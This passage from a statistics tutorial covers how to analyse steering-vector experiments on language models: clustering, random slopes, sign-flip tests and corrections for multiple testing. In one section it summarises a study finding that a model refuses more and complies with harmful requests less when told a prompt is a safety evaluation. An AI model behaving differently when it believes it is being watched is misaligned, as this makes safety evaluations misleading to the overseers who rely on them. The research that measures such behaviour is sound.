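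- **Clustering or random slopes.** The formula for the average slope applies, and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.00025 + 0.000045} = 0.0172$.

For each analysis, the table shows the test statistic (the slope of 0.03 divided by its standard error) and the value it would have with 200 answers per cell if the observed slope stayed the same. The last two columns give the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.05 if steering had no average effect on statements of this kind.

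| Analysis | Standard error | Statistic, 20 answers per cell | Statistic, 200 per cell | False positives, 20 per cell | False positives, 200 per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring statements | 0.0150 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 9% | 56% |
| Statement intercepts only | 0.0068 | 4.4 | 13.9 | 44% | 79% |
| Clustering or random slopes | 0.0172 | 1.75 | 1.9 | 5% | 5% |

With 20 answers per cell, the p-value is just below 0.05 if the analysis ignores which statement each answer is about, and about 0.00001 if the model includes only random intercepts for statements. It is about 0.09 with standard errors clustered by statement or with random slopes. With ten times as many answers, the first two analyses would wrongly show overwhelming evidence of an effect, while the p-value from clustering or random slopes would barely change.

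The intercept-only model is the most misleading because it corrects only one of two errors that partly offset each other. An analysis that ignores statements counts differences in level between them as noise, which makes the standard error too large, since these differences cannot affect the slope in a balanced design. It also treats every answer as independent evidence about one common slope, which makes the standard error too small. With 20 answers per cell, the two errors happen to nearly cancel. Adding random intercepts corrects the first error but keeps the assumption of a common slope, so the standard error is too small.

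The mistake is easy to overlook because a researcher who fits such a model can truthfully write that it accounts for repeated answers to the same statement. But its standard error of 0.0068 is almost the same as the 0.007 that applies to a claim about these 40 statements only, so the model doesn't support a claim about other statements like them.

### Keeping the random slopes

By 2013, psycholinguists had largely replaced Clark's pair of F tests, one by people and one by items, with mixed models. In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy, Scheepers and Tily (2013) simulated experiments in which the effect of a manipulation varied across people and items. Mixed models with only random intercepts always generalized worse than the pair of F tests, and in many cases worse than the test by people alone.

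Barr and colleagues recommended the "maximal" model that the design justifies, which includes a random slope for every effect that varies within a unit over which the researcher wants to generalize. In the example data set, each statement appears at all seven coefficients, so the model needs a by-statement random slope for steering. If each statement appeared at only one coefficient, the data would contain no information about its slope, and random intercepts would be enough.

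Bates, Kliegl and colleagues replied in *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (2015) that maximal models are often too complex for the data to support. A model with $k$ random terms per statement has $k(k+1)/2$ variances and covariances to estimate. An intercept and one slope require only 3, but a study that crosses steering with a persona and a reversed answer scale, and includes all interactions, has 8 random terms and therefore 36 such parameters to estimate from 40 statements. The fitting procedure may then fail to converge on a stable solution, or it may return implausible values, such as a correlation of exactly 1. In *Balancing Type I error and power in linear mixed models* (2017), Matuschek and colleagues used simulations to show that maximal models can also lose considerable power. They recommended including only the random effects that the data support.

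This objection matters little in a study with one steering vector and one main hypothesis. If the slopes in the example data set did not vary, including a random slope would leave the standard error at about 0.007 and raise the threshold for significance only from 1.96 to 2.02. In a more complicated study, it makes sense to drop the correlations between random effects, or the random slopes for effects that the researcher is not testing. Dropping the random slope for the effect being tested is much riskier. With few statements, a test for differences in slope has little power, so a non-significant result is a poor reason to assume a common slope. The software may also estimate the variance of the slopes as zero, which leaves a model with only random intercepts that the researcher did not choose. If a model with random slopes will not converge, the researcher can still fit a slope to each statement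 and run a t-test on the slopes.

### Corrections for few clusters

With few clusters, clustered standard errors are too small on average, because the formula uses deviations from an average estimated from the same clusters. They are also imprecise, so dividing an estimate by its standard error produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution would. The false positive rates below assume the uncorrected formula, a threshold of 1.96, equal numbers of answers and normally distributed slopes.

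| Statements | False positives at an intended rate of 5% |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 40 | 6% |

These are best cases, in which a simple correction restores the rate to 5%. The researcher multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$ and uses a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which raises the threshold to 2.02 for 40 statements and 2.78 for five.

Real data are often less balanced, for example because a model refuses some statements more often than others. A few statements with many valid answers can then dominate the result. Bell and McCaffrey proposed a correction for such cases in *Bias Reduction in Standard Errors for Linear Regression with Multi-Stage Samples* (2002). It enlarges each cluster's residuals to make up for the cluster's own influence on the fitted line and estimates the degrees of freedom from the data. If a few clusters dominate,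 the degrees of freedom can be far below $n-1$.

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008) recommended the wild cluster bootstrap in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*. (This is the economist Douglas Miller, not the Miller of the formulas above.) For a steering study it works as follows:

1. Fit the regression with the effect of steering fixed at zero, and keep the residuals.
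2. For each statement, toss a coin. On heads leave all its residuals unchanged, and on tails reverse the sign of all of them.
3. Add these residuals to the fitted values to create an artificial data set in which steering has no average effect.
4. Estimate the slope in the artificial data and divide it by its clustered standard error.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial statistics at least as large, ignoring the sign, as the real one.

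In simulations by Cameron and colleagues, this procedure reduced the false positive rate from about 10% to the intended 5%. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), a paper on planning the precision of language-model evaluations, cites both corrections.

In a balanced design, the coin tosses reverse the signs of some of the fitted slopes. Five statements give only 32 combinations of signs, and two of these, the observed signs and their complete reversal, always count towards the p-value. The p-value therefore cannot fall below 2/32, or about 0.06, however consistent the statements are. With six statements the minimum is about 0.03. The method also assumes that the statements' deviations are roughly symmetric, so one statement with a very large slope can still distort the result.

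### Normal approximations for yes-or-no scores

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, studied small samples of right-or-wrong answers, which behave like "agree" or "disagree" answers. They chose 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 data sets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often an interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. When a model gives the same answer to every question, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

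Clustering did not solve the problem. Bowyer and colleagues simulated groups of questions with a success rate $\theta_t$ for each group,

$$\theta_t \sim \text{Beta}(d\theta,\, d(1-\theta)).$$

The group rates vary around the overall rate $\theta$, and they vary more when $d$ is smaller. In small samples, intervals from clustered standard errors still contained the true rate less often than intended. Only the intervals from a Bayesian method, which updated a prior distribution for $\theta$ and $d$ with the data, contained it about as often as intended at every sample size.

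This comparison favours the Bayesian method somewhat, because its prior matched the distribution that generated the data. When the researchers changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones. They write that they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such clustered data. They did not test the wild cluster bootstrap or Bell and McCaffrey's correction.

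These results matter most when an answer occurs close to 0% or 100% of the time, as with rare refusals. Slopes fitted to ratings from 1 to 5 are seldom close to such limits, and a t-test on 40 slopes should be adequate unless a few are extreme.

### Clustering by questionnaire or topic

Statements can be related to each other. Suppose the 40 statements in the example data set cover eight topics with five statements each, and the fitted slopes within a topic have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is $1 + 0.3 \times 4 = 2.2$, so the standard error grows from 0.0172 to 0.0255. With eight clusters, the threshold is 2.36 instead of 2.02. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from −0.03 to 0.09 when clustering by topic, compared with −0.005 to 0.065 when clustering by statement.

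*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* is a good example of clustering at the higher level. The researchers gave 45 questionnaires to 50 language models and found that one underlying dimension accounted for 47% of the differences in the models' questionnaire scores. To interpret this dimension, they had people rate 289 statements on six properties and tested which properties predicted how strongly a statement correlated with it. Statements from one questionnaire share a subject, a style and an answer scale, so the researchers clustered the standard errors by questionnaire, which left 44 clusters.

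Two properties had confidence intervals that excluded zero. Statements about inner life correlated more positively with the dimension (0.23, interval 0.05 to 0.41), and socially desirable statements correlated more negatively (−0.41, interval −0.65 to −0.16). Using a t distribution with 43 degrees of freedom would widen these intervals by only about 3%. Clustering by statement, with one correlation per statement, would have treated all 289 statements as independent.

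The right level of clustering depends on what the researcher sampled. If the topics are a sample from many possible topics, the researcher should cluster standard errors by topic, even if this leaves few clusters. If they are the complete set of interest, as the five traits are in a Big Five inventory, clustering by trait is unnecessary. It would also leave only five clusters, too few for a reliable standard error. The researcher can instead estimate the effect separately for each trait, clustering by statement.

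### Random slopes by conversation

In their steering experiment, Martorell and Bianchi asked each steered model for a rating after every turn of 40 ten-turn conversations. For each of the four states, they fitted one mixed model to the ratings of all eight language models. Each mixed model had a separate average steering effect for each language model, random steering slopes for conversations, and random intercepts for conversations, turns and topics.

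After correction for 32 tests, steering moved the rating significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. In two it moved the rating significantly the opposite way, once by 4.6 points on the scale from 0 to 9, and in the other five the change was not significant. Because the model included random slopes, these results support claims about other conversations of this kind, but not about other questions. Each state had only one wording, so its forty conversations are like repeated answers to one statement in different contexts. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

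The confidence intervals also depend on the assumption that all eight language models have the same slope variance and the same scatter variance. The mixed model estimates a single value for each variance, so the eight intervals for each state have nearly the same width. For LLaMA 3B, the researchers also report intervals from resampling its 40 conversations, which are three to six times narrower.

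| State | Change in LLaMA 3B's rating (mixed model) | Interval from the mixed model | Interval from resampling conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.66 | 0.40 to 0.51 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.88 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 2.51 to 2.99 | 2.67 to 2.83 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 1.33 to 1.75 | 1.48 to 1.59 |

LLaMA 3B apparently responds more consistently than the average model, so the shared variance makes its intervals too wide and presumably makes those of the least consistent models too narrow. This would hardly matter for shifts of several points, but it could matter for a small shift, such as the 0.27-point change in Qwen 7B's happiness rating (interval 0.06 to 0.48). Fitting a separate mixed model to each language model would avoid the problem.

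### An audit with ten dilemmas

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked whether language models give individualist advice to people from collectivist societies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash advised users from ten countries on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Two other language models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata subtracted a score based on World Values Survey answers from the user's country. The 840 responses averaged 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores (t = 15.65).

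That statistic treats the responses as independent, although there are only ten dilemmas. As a check, Jeripity Venkata fitted three mixed models, with random intercepts for dilemmas, countries, or combinations of the two. The resulting z-statistics, which are for Claude alone, ranged from 3.86 to 6.81. They should be compared with Claude's original t-statistic of 10.80, not with 15.65. Claude gave 28 responses per dilemma and the correlation within dilemmas was 0.27, so the design effect is 8.3. Dividing 10.80 by the square root of 8.3 gives about 3.75, which is a similar fall.

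Counting related responses as independent makes the standard error too small, which makes it easier to reject the hypothesis of no bias. The paper nevertheless concludes that the original t-test was "conservative with respect to clustering", on the mistaken grounds that inflated degrees of freedom make rejection harder. Its own mixed models show the error, since all three gave Claude a smaller statistic than the original test.

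Random intercepts are enough for this claim because it concerns an average level, not a change. They would not be enough to compare language models, since the difference between Claude and Gemini may vary from one dilemma to another. None of the three mixed models includes separate random effects for both dilemmas and countries, so each leaves out some of the uncertainty.

A simpler analysis would use the ten dilemma averages, and the published results allow part of it. The text gives five of the averages, which range from −0.26 for challenging a manager to 1.85 for a woman's career after marriage. The overall average of 0.76 fixes the sum of the other five. The variance is smallest if those five are equal, so the t-statistic for all three models together is at most 3.4. With nine degrees of freedom, the p-value is at least about 0.008. The evidence for an individualist lean is therefore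 still fairly good if other dilemmas would resemble these ten, but it is far weaker than one would infer from a t-statistic of 15.65.

### A pilot study with twenty items

In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested whether models behave differently when told that a prompt is part of a safety evaluation. They wrote 20 requests, some harmful and some harmless, in two paraphrases each. Every paraphrase appeared as an evaluation, as a live user's message and as a neutral request, and each model responded seven times to each version. This gives 840 responses per model but only 20 independent items.

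The researchers used the 20 items as the sample in their main tests. Under the evaluation framing, OLMo-3-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, refused 11.8 percentage points more often than under the neutral framing (p = 0.007) and complied with harmful requests 3.6 points less often than under the live framing (p = 0.024). The second result depends on only six items, which all moved in the same direction, because the other fourteen showed no difference. With six items, an exact version of the test cannot produce a p-value below 2/64, or 0.031, so the reported 0.024 must rely on a normal approximation.

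Burnat and Davidson also tested whether the effect of the evaluation framing differs between OLMo-3-Instruct and its base model. They report several analyses of this difference.

| Analysis | Refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard errors clustered by item | p = 0.050 | p = 0.025 |
| Bootstrap that resamples items | p = 0.062 | p = 0.18 |
| Bayesian model with random intercepts | 95% interval excludes zero | 95% interval excludes zero |

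The researchers keep the p-value of 0.025 as their main result for harmful compliance. They attribute the p-value of 0.18 to resamples with almost no harmful responses, which make the estimated standard errors unstable, and they note that 99.5% of the resamples agreed on the direction of the effect. This explanation is plausible, but the scarcity of harmful responses also undermines the clustered standard error. One item produced 29 of OLMo-3-Instruct's 48 harmful responses, and when a single cluster contributes that much, neither p-value is reliable. The direction of the effect is better supported than its significance.

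The Bayesian model adds less support than it seems to. For refusals, its uncertainty is a little over half the clustered standard error (0.14 against 0.25). The researchers give several technical reasons, such as an approximation that understates uncertainty in small samples. Another likely reason is that the model has random intercepts for items but no random slopes, so it assumes that the framing affects every item equally.

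They decided against a conventional mixed model as the main analysis because 20 items are too few to estimate its variances well, but they plan to add one as a check in a study of 480 items. They acknowledge that 20 is also a small number of items for clustered standard errors, which is a good reason to rely on the item-level test for now.

In one supplementary analysis, Burnat and Davidson had only seven items left, too few for a test by item, so they compared 98 sets of responses as if the sets were independent. The p-value for refusals fell to 0.001. They correctly warn that this test is anti-conservative, meaning it produces significant results too easily.

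## Fitting a slope for each statement

Clustered standard errors and mixed models reduce a questionnaire to one slope. A researcher can instead fit a separate line to each statement and analyse the 40 slopes. In a balanced design, this gives the same test of the average slope and also shows which statements had a change in responses.

### The procedure

1. For each statement, fit a least-squares line with the steering coefficient on the horizontal axis and the answer score on the vertical axis.
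2. Keep the slope and its standard error.
3. Sort the slopes and plot them from lowest to highest, each with its confidence interval.

If statement $i$ has $n_i$ answers $y$ at coefficients $x$, and $r$ is an answer's vertical distance from the fitted line, the slope and its standard error are

$$\hat{b}_i = \frac{\sum(x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sum(x-\bar{x})^2}, \qquad \text{SE}_i = \sqrt{\frac{\sum r^2}{(n_i-2)\sum(x-\bar{x})^2}}.$$

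The sums run over all answers to the statement. In the example data set, each statement has 140 answers, which scatter by 0.5 points. Their squared coefficients also sum to 140, so each slope has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{140} = 0.042$.

The 40 fitted slopes have a standard deviation of about 0.109, so in the plot they would run from roughly −0.2 to 0.26. If all statements shared one slope, scatter in the answers would give the fitted slopes a standard deviation of only 0.042, so most of the spread comes from real differences between statements. Subtracting the variance due to scatter gives the standard deviation of the true slopes, $\sqrt{0.109^2 - 0.042^2} = 0.10$.

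The researcher can now ask whether the average slope is zero and which statements moved. These questions need different tests because the uncertainty in the average slope comes mostly from differences between statements, while the uncertainty in a single statement's slope comes from the scatter of that statement's own answers.

### Testing the average slope

Psychologists have analysed slopes in this way for decades. Lorch and Myers (1990), in *Regression analyses of repeated measures data in cognitive research*, argued that two common analyses of repeated measurements used the wrong error terms, and proposed a better analysis. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Easy methods for extracting individual regression slopes*, explain the version that became popular. Their example is the finding that people respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the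 right. For each participant, the researcher fits a line to the difference in response time between the hands, with the number on the horizontal axis. A one-sample t-test then compares the participants' slopes with zero.

In a steering study, statements take the place of participants:

$$t = \frac{\bar{b}}{s_b/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.03}{0.109/\sqrt{40}} = 1.75.$$

Here $s_b$ is the standard deviation of the fitted slopes. With 39 degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.09, the same as with clustered standard errors. The number of answers doesn't appear in the formula, so the researcher can't mistake 5,600 answers for 5,600 independent observations. Pfister and colleagues note that the method assumes a straight-line relationship for each participant and doesn't measure how much variance the predictor explains.

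The t-test also assumes that the slopes are roughly normally distributed. A sign-flip test replaces this with the assumption that, if steering has no average effect, the slopes are symmetric around zero. A slope of 0.12 was then just as likely to come out as −0.12. The researcher gives every slope a random sign, calculates the average, and repeats this $P$ times. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on evaluating small improvements in models, gives the p-value as

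$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{|\bar{b}^{*}| \geq |\bar{b}|\}}{1+P},$$

where $\#$ counts the random averages $\bar{b}^{*}$ that are at least as far from zero as the real one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which relies on sign-flip tests instead of t-tests for most of its measurements, explains the added 1. The observed arrangement of signs is itself one of those that chance could have produced. Without the 1, the p-value could be zero, and as Hemerik (2026) points out in *Multiple Testing*, a valid p-value can't be zero in practice. With 10,000 random arrangements the smallest possible value is about 0.0001.

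A computer can go through every arrangement of signs if there are few slopes. Twenty slopes have about a million arrangements, and forty have about a trillion. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of code editing with language models, used every arrangement for up to 20 tasks but drew 100,000 at random for 36 tasks. In the example data set, the sign-flip test would give a p-value of about 0.09, like the t-test. In a balanced design, the sign-flip test is the same as the wild cluster bootstrap. Flipping signs doesn't change the sum of the squared slopes, so ranking the arrangements by their average slope or by their t-statistic gives the same order.

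Symmetry matters more when there are fewer statements. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves that the false positive rate stays at or below the intended rate in samples of any size if the values are symmetric. With skewed values, it approaches the intended rate only as the sample grows.

The t-test and the sign-flip test can disagree when a few statements produce the whole effect. If four of 40 slopes have the same positive value and the rest are exactly zero, the t-test is just significant. The sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.125, because flipping a zero changes nothing and 2 of the 16 sign arrangements of the other four slopes are as extreme as the observed one.

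### Unequal numbers of answers

When every statement has the same number of answers at every coefficient, the average of the fitted slopes equals both the slope of one line through all the answers and the average slope in a mixed model. The three estimates differ when some statements have fewer answers, because they weight the statements differently.

Suppose the model answers 20 of the 40 statements every time but refuses the other 20 so often that only two answers per cell remain. The average slope is 0.05 for the fully answered statements and zero for the others.

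| Analysis | Weight of a fully answered statement relative to a sparsely answered one | Estimated average slope |
|---|---|---|
| t-test or sign-flip test across slopes | 1 | 0.025 |
| Mixed model with random slopes | 2.4 | 0.035 |
| Regression with statement intercepts and one common slope | 10 | 0.045 |

Clustering the standard errors of the regression in the last row would change them but not the estimate of 0.045. If the number of answers were unrelated to the slopes, all three methods would estimate the same quantity, and the mixed model would usually be the most precise. Here they are related, so the researcher has to decide what to average over. A claim about the average statement calls for weighting all statements equally. The extra noise from statements with few answers is already included in $s_b$, so the t-test approximately accounts for it.

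A mixed model can also produce a slope for each statement, but it shrinks these slopes towards the average, more strongly when a statement has few answers. With the example data set's average slope of 0.03, a fitted slope of 0.20 would become 0.17 for a statement with 140 answers and 0.09 for one with 14. Such slopes are better predictions on average, but they make statements with different numbers of answers hard to compare. In *Dissociable contributions of cortical thickness and surface area to cognitive ageing*, researchers had planned to measure each participant's decline with slopes from mixed models, but they switched to separate regressions because shrinkage would have affected people with two measurements differently from people with three. The overall pattern of results was the same either way.

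### Which statements moved

To find which statements the vector affected, the researcher divides each slope by its own standard error. Repeated answers are the right observations here because each claim concerns a single statement. In the example data set, a slope is significant at the 0.05 level if it is at least 0.084 in either direction. If the slopes are normally distributed, about 12 of the 40 statements will have significantly positive slopes and about 6 will have significantly negative ones. If the vector had no effect on any statement, only about 2 slopes would reach significance. Running 40 tests requires a stricter threshold than 0.05, but chance alone would almost never produce 18 significant slopes.

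The vector changes the answers to many statements, although its average effect is not significantly different from zero. A researcher who tested only the average might conclude that the vector does nothing, while one who ran only the 40 separate tests might report the 12 successes as evidence that it makes the model more agreeable.

The remaining 22 or so statements may still have nonzero slopes, since a statement with a true slope of 0.03 would reach significance only about 11% of the time.

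*Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) reports an average effect that hides changes in how individual items rank. People often take "some" to mean "not all", but seldom take "warm" to mean "not hot". Cho steered the internal representations of four open-weight models towards such readings, using 121 pairs of words. Steering all pairs equally made the readings much more common in every model (p < 0.001). But it also scrambled the order of the pairs' preferences, whose rank correlation before and after steering was between −0.02 and 0.05.

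Noise in the unsteered preferences could also produce correlations near zero, since these readings were rare before steering. Noise is probably not the whole explanation, because the correlations with the same unsteered preferences rose to between 0.27 and 0.39 when Cho varied the strength of steering from pair to pair.

### Exact scores

The tests for single statements rely on the scatter of repeated answers. If the researcher calculates scores directly from next-token probabilities or logits, as Braun did, there is no scatter. The same prompt at the same coefficient gives the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. Each statement then has seven scores, one per coefficient.

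Statistical software will still report a standard error and a p-value for each slope. It calculates them by treating the distances between the seven scores and the fitted line as random noise. With exact scores, these distances arise only because the response is curved, and rerunning the experiment would produce the same distances.

Suppose the exact score of one statement is $y = 0.1x + cx^2$. On the seven coefficients of the example data set, the fitted slope is 0.1 whatever the value of $c$, but the p-value is 0.004 if $c$ is 0.05 and 0.25 if $c$ is 0.2. Chance plays no part in either slope, so the p-value only reflects the size of the slope relative to the curvature.

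The distances are not independent either, because a smooth curve that lies above the line at one coefficient usually lies above it at the next. Adding coefficients therefore makes the result look more certain without adding much information. If the researcher scored the same curve with $c = 0.2$ at 61 coefficients instead of seven between −1.5 and 1.5, the p-value would drop from 0.25 to about 0.00001.

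The test of the average slope does not have this problem, because it uses the differences between statements. Exact scores even make it slightly more precise. In the example data set, the standard error of the average slope would fall from 0.017 to 0.016, and the p-value from 0.09 to about 0.065.

To test a single statement, the researcher can create real replicates by writing several paraphrases of it and fitting a slope to each. With five paraphrases, a t-test has four degrees of freedom, and the average slope must be at least 1.24 times the standard deviation of the five slopes to be significant at the two-sided 5% level. The p-value then has a clear meaning because it refers to other wordings of the same statement.

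A researcher could instead describe the slopes without testing them, reporting how many exceed a size chosen in advance, such as 0.05 points per unit, and in which direction. This is honest as long as the researcher makes claims only about these statements in these exact words.

### Statements that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report how much the effect of steering varies between examples. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 data sets, most of which contain 1,000 model-written statements or questions about one behaviour. They used the logit difference between the two permitted answers as the score, and the same seven coefficients as in the example data set. They called the slope of the fitted line "steerability" and calculated it for each data set and each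 example. An example is "anti-steerable" if its slope is negative, meaning that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

In several data sets, nearly half the examples were anti-steerable, about what one would expect from a vector with no consistent effect on the behaviour. In data sets with a low median slope, the slopes often formed two separate clusters, sometimes with one below zero.

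Part of the reason was the format of the answers. For many data sets, how well the vector worked depended on whether the answer that fits the behaviour was labelled "A" or "B", and the same was true of "Yes" and "No". Suppose a vector adds 0.2 logits per unit of coefficient to the behaviour and 0.5 to the letter "B". The slope is 0.7 when "B" fits the behaviour and −0.3 when "A" does. Half the examples are therefore anti-steerable, although the vector promotes the behaviour equally in every example.

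Tan and colleagues assigned the letters at random, which keeps this bias out of the average slope but not the individual ones. Presenting each example with both assignments and averaging the two slopes would correct the individual slopes too, but applying the vector would still favour one letter. The answer format explained a large share of the variance in slopes for some data sets, but most of the variance remained unexplained for others.

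If the researcher samples answers, the share of anti-steerable examples also depends on noise. If every statement in the example data set had a true slope of 0.03, about 24% of the fitted slopes would still be negative. A slope of −0.01 also counts the same as a slope of −2, so researchers should report the share alongside a plot of the slopes.

Braun used 36 of these data sets and Llama 2-7B-Chat to look for properties of the training data that predict which vectors are unreliable. An example counted as anti-steerable if its score at a coefficient of 1 was lower than its unsteered score, so this measure uses a single difference instead of a slope. On average, about a third of examples were anti-steerable, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across data sets.

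Two properties predicted a lower share. One was agreement in direction. When the activation differences from individual pairs of training prompts pointed in nearly the same direction as the steering vector, fewer examples moved the wrong way. The other was how well the vector separates the two kinds of training prompt. Braun projected all activations onto the steering direction and calculated

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}},$$

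where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of prompts that end with and without the behaviour, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. The evidence is a correlation across 36 data sets for one model, so it supports this explanation without establishing it.

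Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such relationship across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation between the separation of their training examples and the success of steering was −0.045, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong positive correlation but not a weak one. However, they measured separation as the distance between the averages, whereas $d'$ divides that distance by the spread, so the two results don't directly conflict.

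Braun also compared vectors trained on seven kinds of prompt. Their success was strongly correlated across data sets, so behaviours that were easy to steer with one kind of vector were usually easy to steer with another. The correlations across individual examples were much more mixed, and some were negative. A list of statements that moved the wrong way may therefore apply only to the vector used to produce it, even if every slope is estimated exactly.

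### Responses that are not straight lines

A slope is a good summary only if the response is roughly a straight line. If a score rises from 20 to 80 and falls back to 20 symmetrically, the fitted slope is zero. Bas and Novak tested steering coefficients from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100 for trait expression, coherence and relevance. Trait expression typically rose at first, peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Most behaviours had a negative slope over the whole range, even though moderate steering had increased the trait.

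This is less of a worry for the narrow range that Tan and colleagues used. Both studies calculated vectors as plain differences between average activations, so coefficients up to 1.5 correspond to the low end of Bas and Novak's range, although the models differ. Logit differences should also respond more linearly than probabilities.

When researchers compare two slopes, or two effects at the same coefficient, a weaker effect can mean either that steering has a lower maximum effect or that the model needs a larger coefficient to reach the same maximum. Pharmacologists call a drug's maximum effect its efficacy, and call a drug potent if it works at low doses. In an invented example, steering changes the score of statement A by up to one point and reaches half of that at a coefficient of 4. Statement B has the same maximum but reaches half of it only at 6. Statement C reaches half its maximum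 at 4, like A, but its maximum is only 0.46 points.

| Steering coefficient | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C | B divided by A | C divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.46 |

A researcher who tested only a coefficient of 5 would find B and C equally hard to steer. At a coefficient of 12, B moves almost as much as A, while C still moves less than half as much.

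*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) reports this ambiguity in real data. The study compared the effect of steering a model in ordinary chat with the effect when the same model acts as a tool-using agent. Researchers had summarised such comparisons by the ratio of the two effects. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the ratio was above 1 at some coefficients and below 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. At one coefficient for each model, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both had ratios close to 1. But to reach half the maximum effect, Llama needed a larger coefficient as an agent than in chat (5.9 versus 4.8), while Qwen needed a smaller one (20.6 versus 33.0).

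Pinto therefore recommends comparing the coefficients at which steering reaches half its maximum effect. This requires a range of coefficients that includes that point, which a study of small shifts may not have. Slopes from a narrow range can still be used to test whether responses shifted at all, but they are weak evidence that one statement is inherently more steerable than another.

### Fixing the range and checking the line

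The simplest safeguard is to fix the range of coefficients before looking at the results. Otherwise a researcher can make an effect look stronger by dropping the coefficients beyond its peak. Tan and colleagues used coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, then recalculated the slopes with other ranges, which hardly changed the overall trends. A researcher without a standard range can choose one using a separate set of statements.

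The range should also end before the answers stop being valid. Pinto had to exclude one case in which the response climbed almost to its maximum at a coefficient of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, after the model's output had become incoherent. According to the curve fitted to these data, the agent needed a coefficient about 20 units larger than in chat to reach half the effect. Judging by where the response first crossed the halfway point, it needed one about 4 units smaller. Pinto accepts a fitted curve only if its halfway point lies below the coefficient at which steering becomes indistinguishable from adding random vectors of the same size. Pinto also requires at least five coefficients that span a fourfold range and lie on both sides of the halfway point.

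For questionnaires, a basic check is the share of valid answers at each coefficient. With logits there are no invalid answers to count, so Tan and colleagues checked that the two permitted answers had the two highest logits. Bas and Novak discarded a score if GPT-4.1 had put less than 25% of its probability on numbers. If too many answers at a coefficient are invalid, it is best to drop that coefficient for all statements to keep the design balanced.

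To test for a bend, the researcher can add a quadratic term to each statement's line:

$$y = a_i + b_i x + c_i x^2 + e.$$

Adding a quadratic term with coefficient $c_i$ does not change the fitted slope $b_i$ when the steering coefficients are symmetric around zero, as in the example data set. A negative $c_i$ indicates an upside-down U. The researcher can test the average of the 40 values of $c_i$ with the same t-test as the slopes, but should also plot them, because opposite bends cancel in the average. For example, if strong steering in either direction pushes all answers towards the middle of the scale, the curves for statements with high ratings bend down and those for statements with low ratings bend up. The quadratic term also does not detect a response that flattens equally at both ends. Fitting a second line to only the steering coefficients from −0.5 to 0.5 can reveal this, but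 the scatter of the answers makes that slope 3.7 times less precise.

A rank-based test can detect a consistent rise or fall even if it doesn't follow a straight line. For each statement, the researcher ranks the seven average scores and calculates their Spearman correlation with the coefficients, which is 1 if the score rises at every step. A t-test or sign-flip test across the 40 correlations then shows whether scores tend to rise with steering. Because ranks don't reflect the size of a change, a rise of 0.001 points at each step counts as much as a rise of a full point. With exact scores, even a negligible trend can therefore give a perfect correlation, so the researcher should also report the slopes. The test also fails to detect an upside-down U, because the rising and falling halves cancel, as they do in a slope.

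## Correcting for many tests

Testing the slope of each of the 40 statements at the 5% level produces two false positives on average if steering has no effect on any of them. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} = 0.87.$$

So a researcher who looks through the slopes for statements that moved will usually find some, whether or not the vector works.

Corrections for multiple testing replace the threshold of 0.05 with stricter ones. Some limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests (the "family"). Others limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. This share counts as zero when no results are declared significant.

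### Three procedures

The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. With $m$ tests and a threshold of 0.05, a result is significant if its p-value is at most $0.05/m$.

Holm's procedure limits the same error rate but relaxes the threshold after each significant result:

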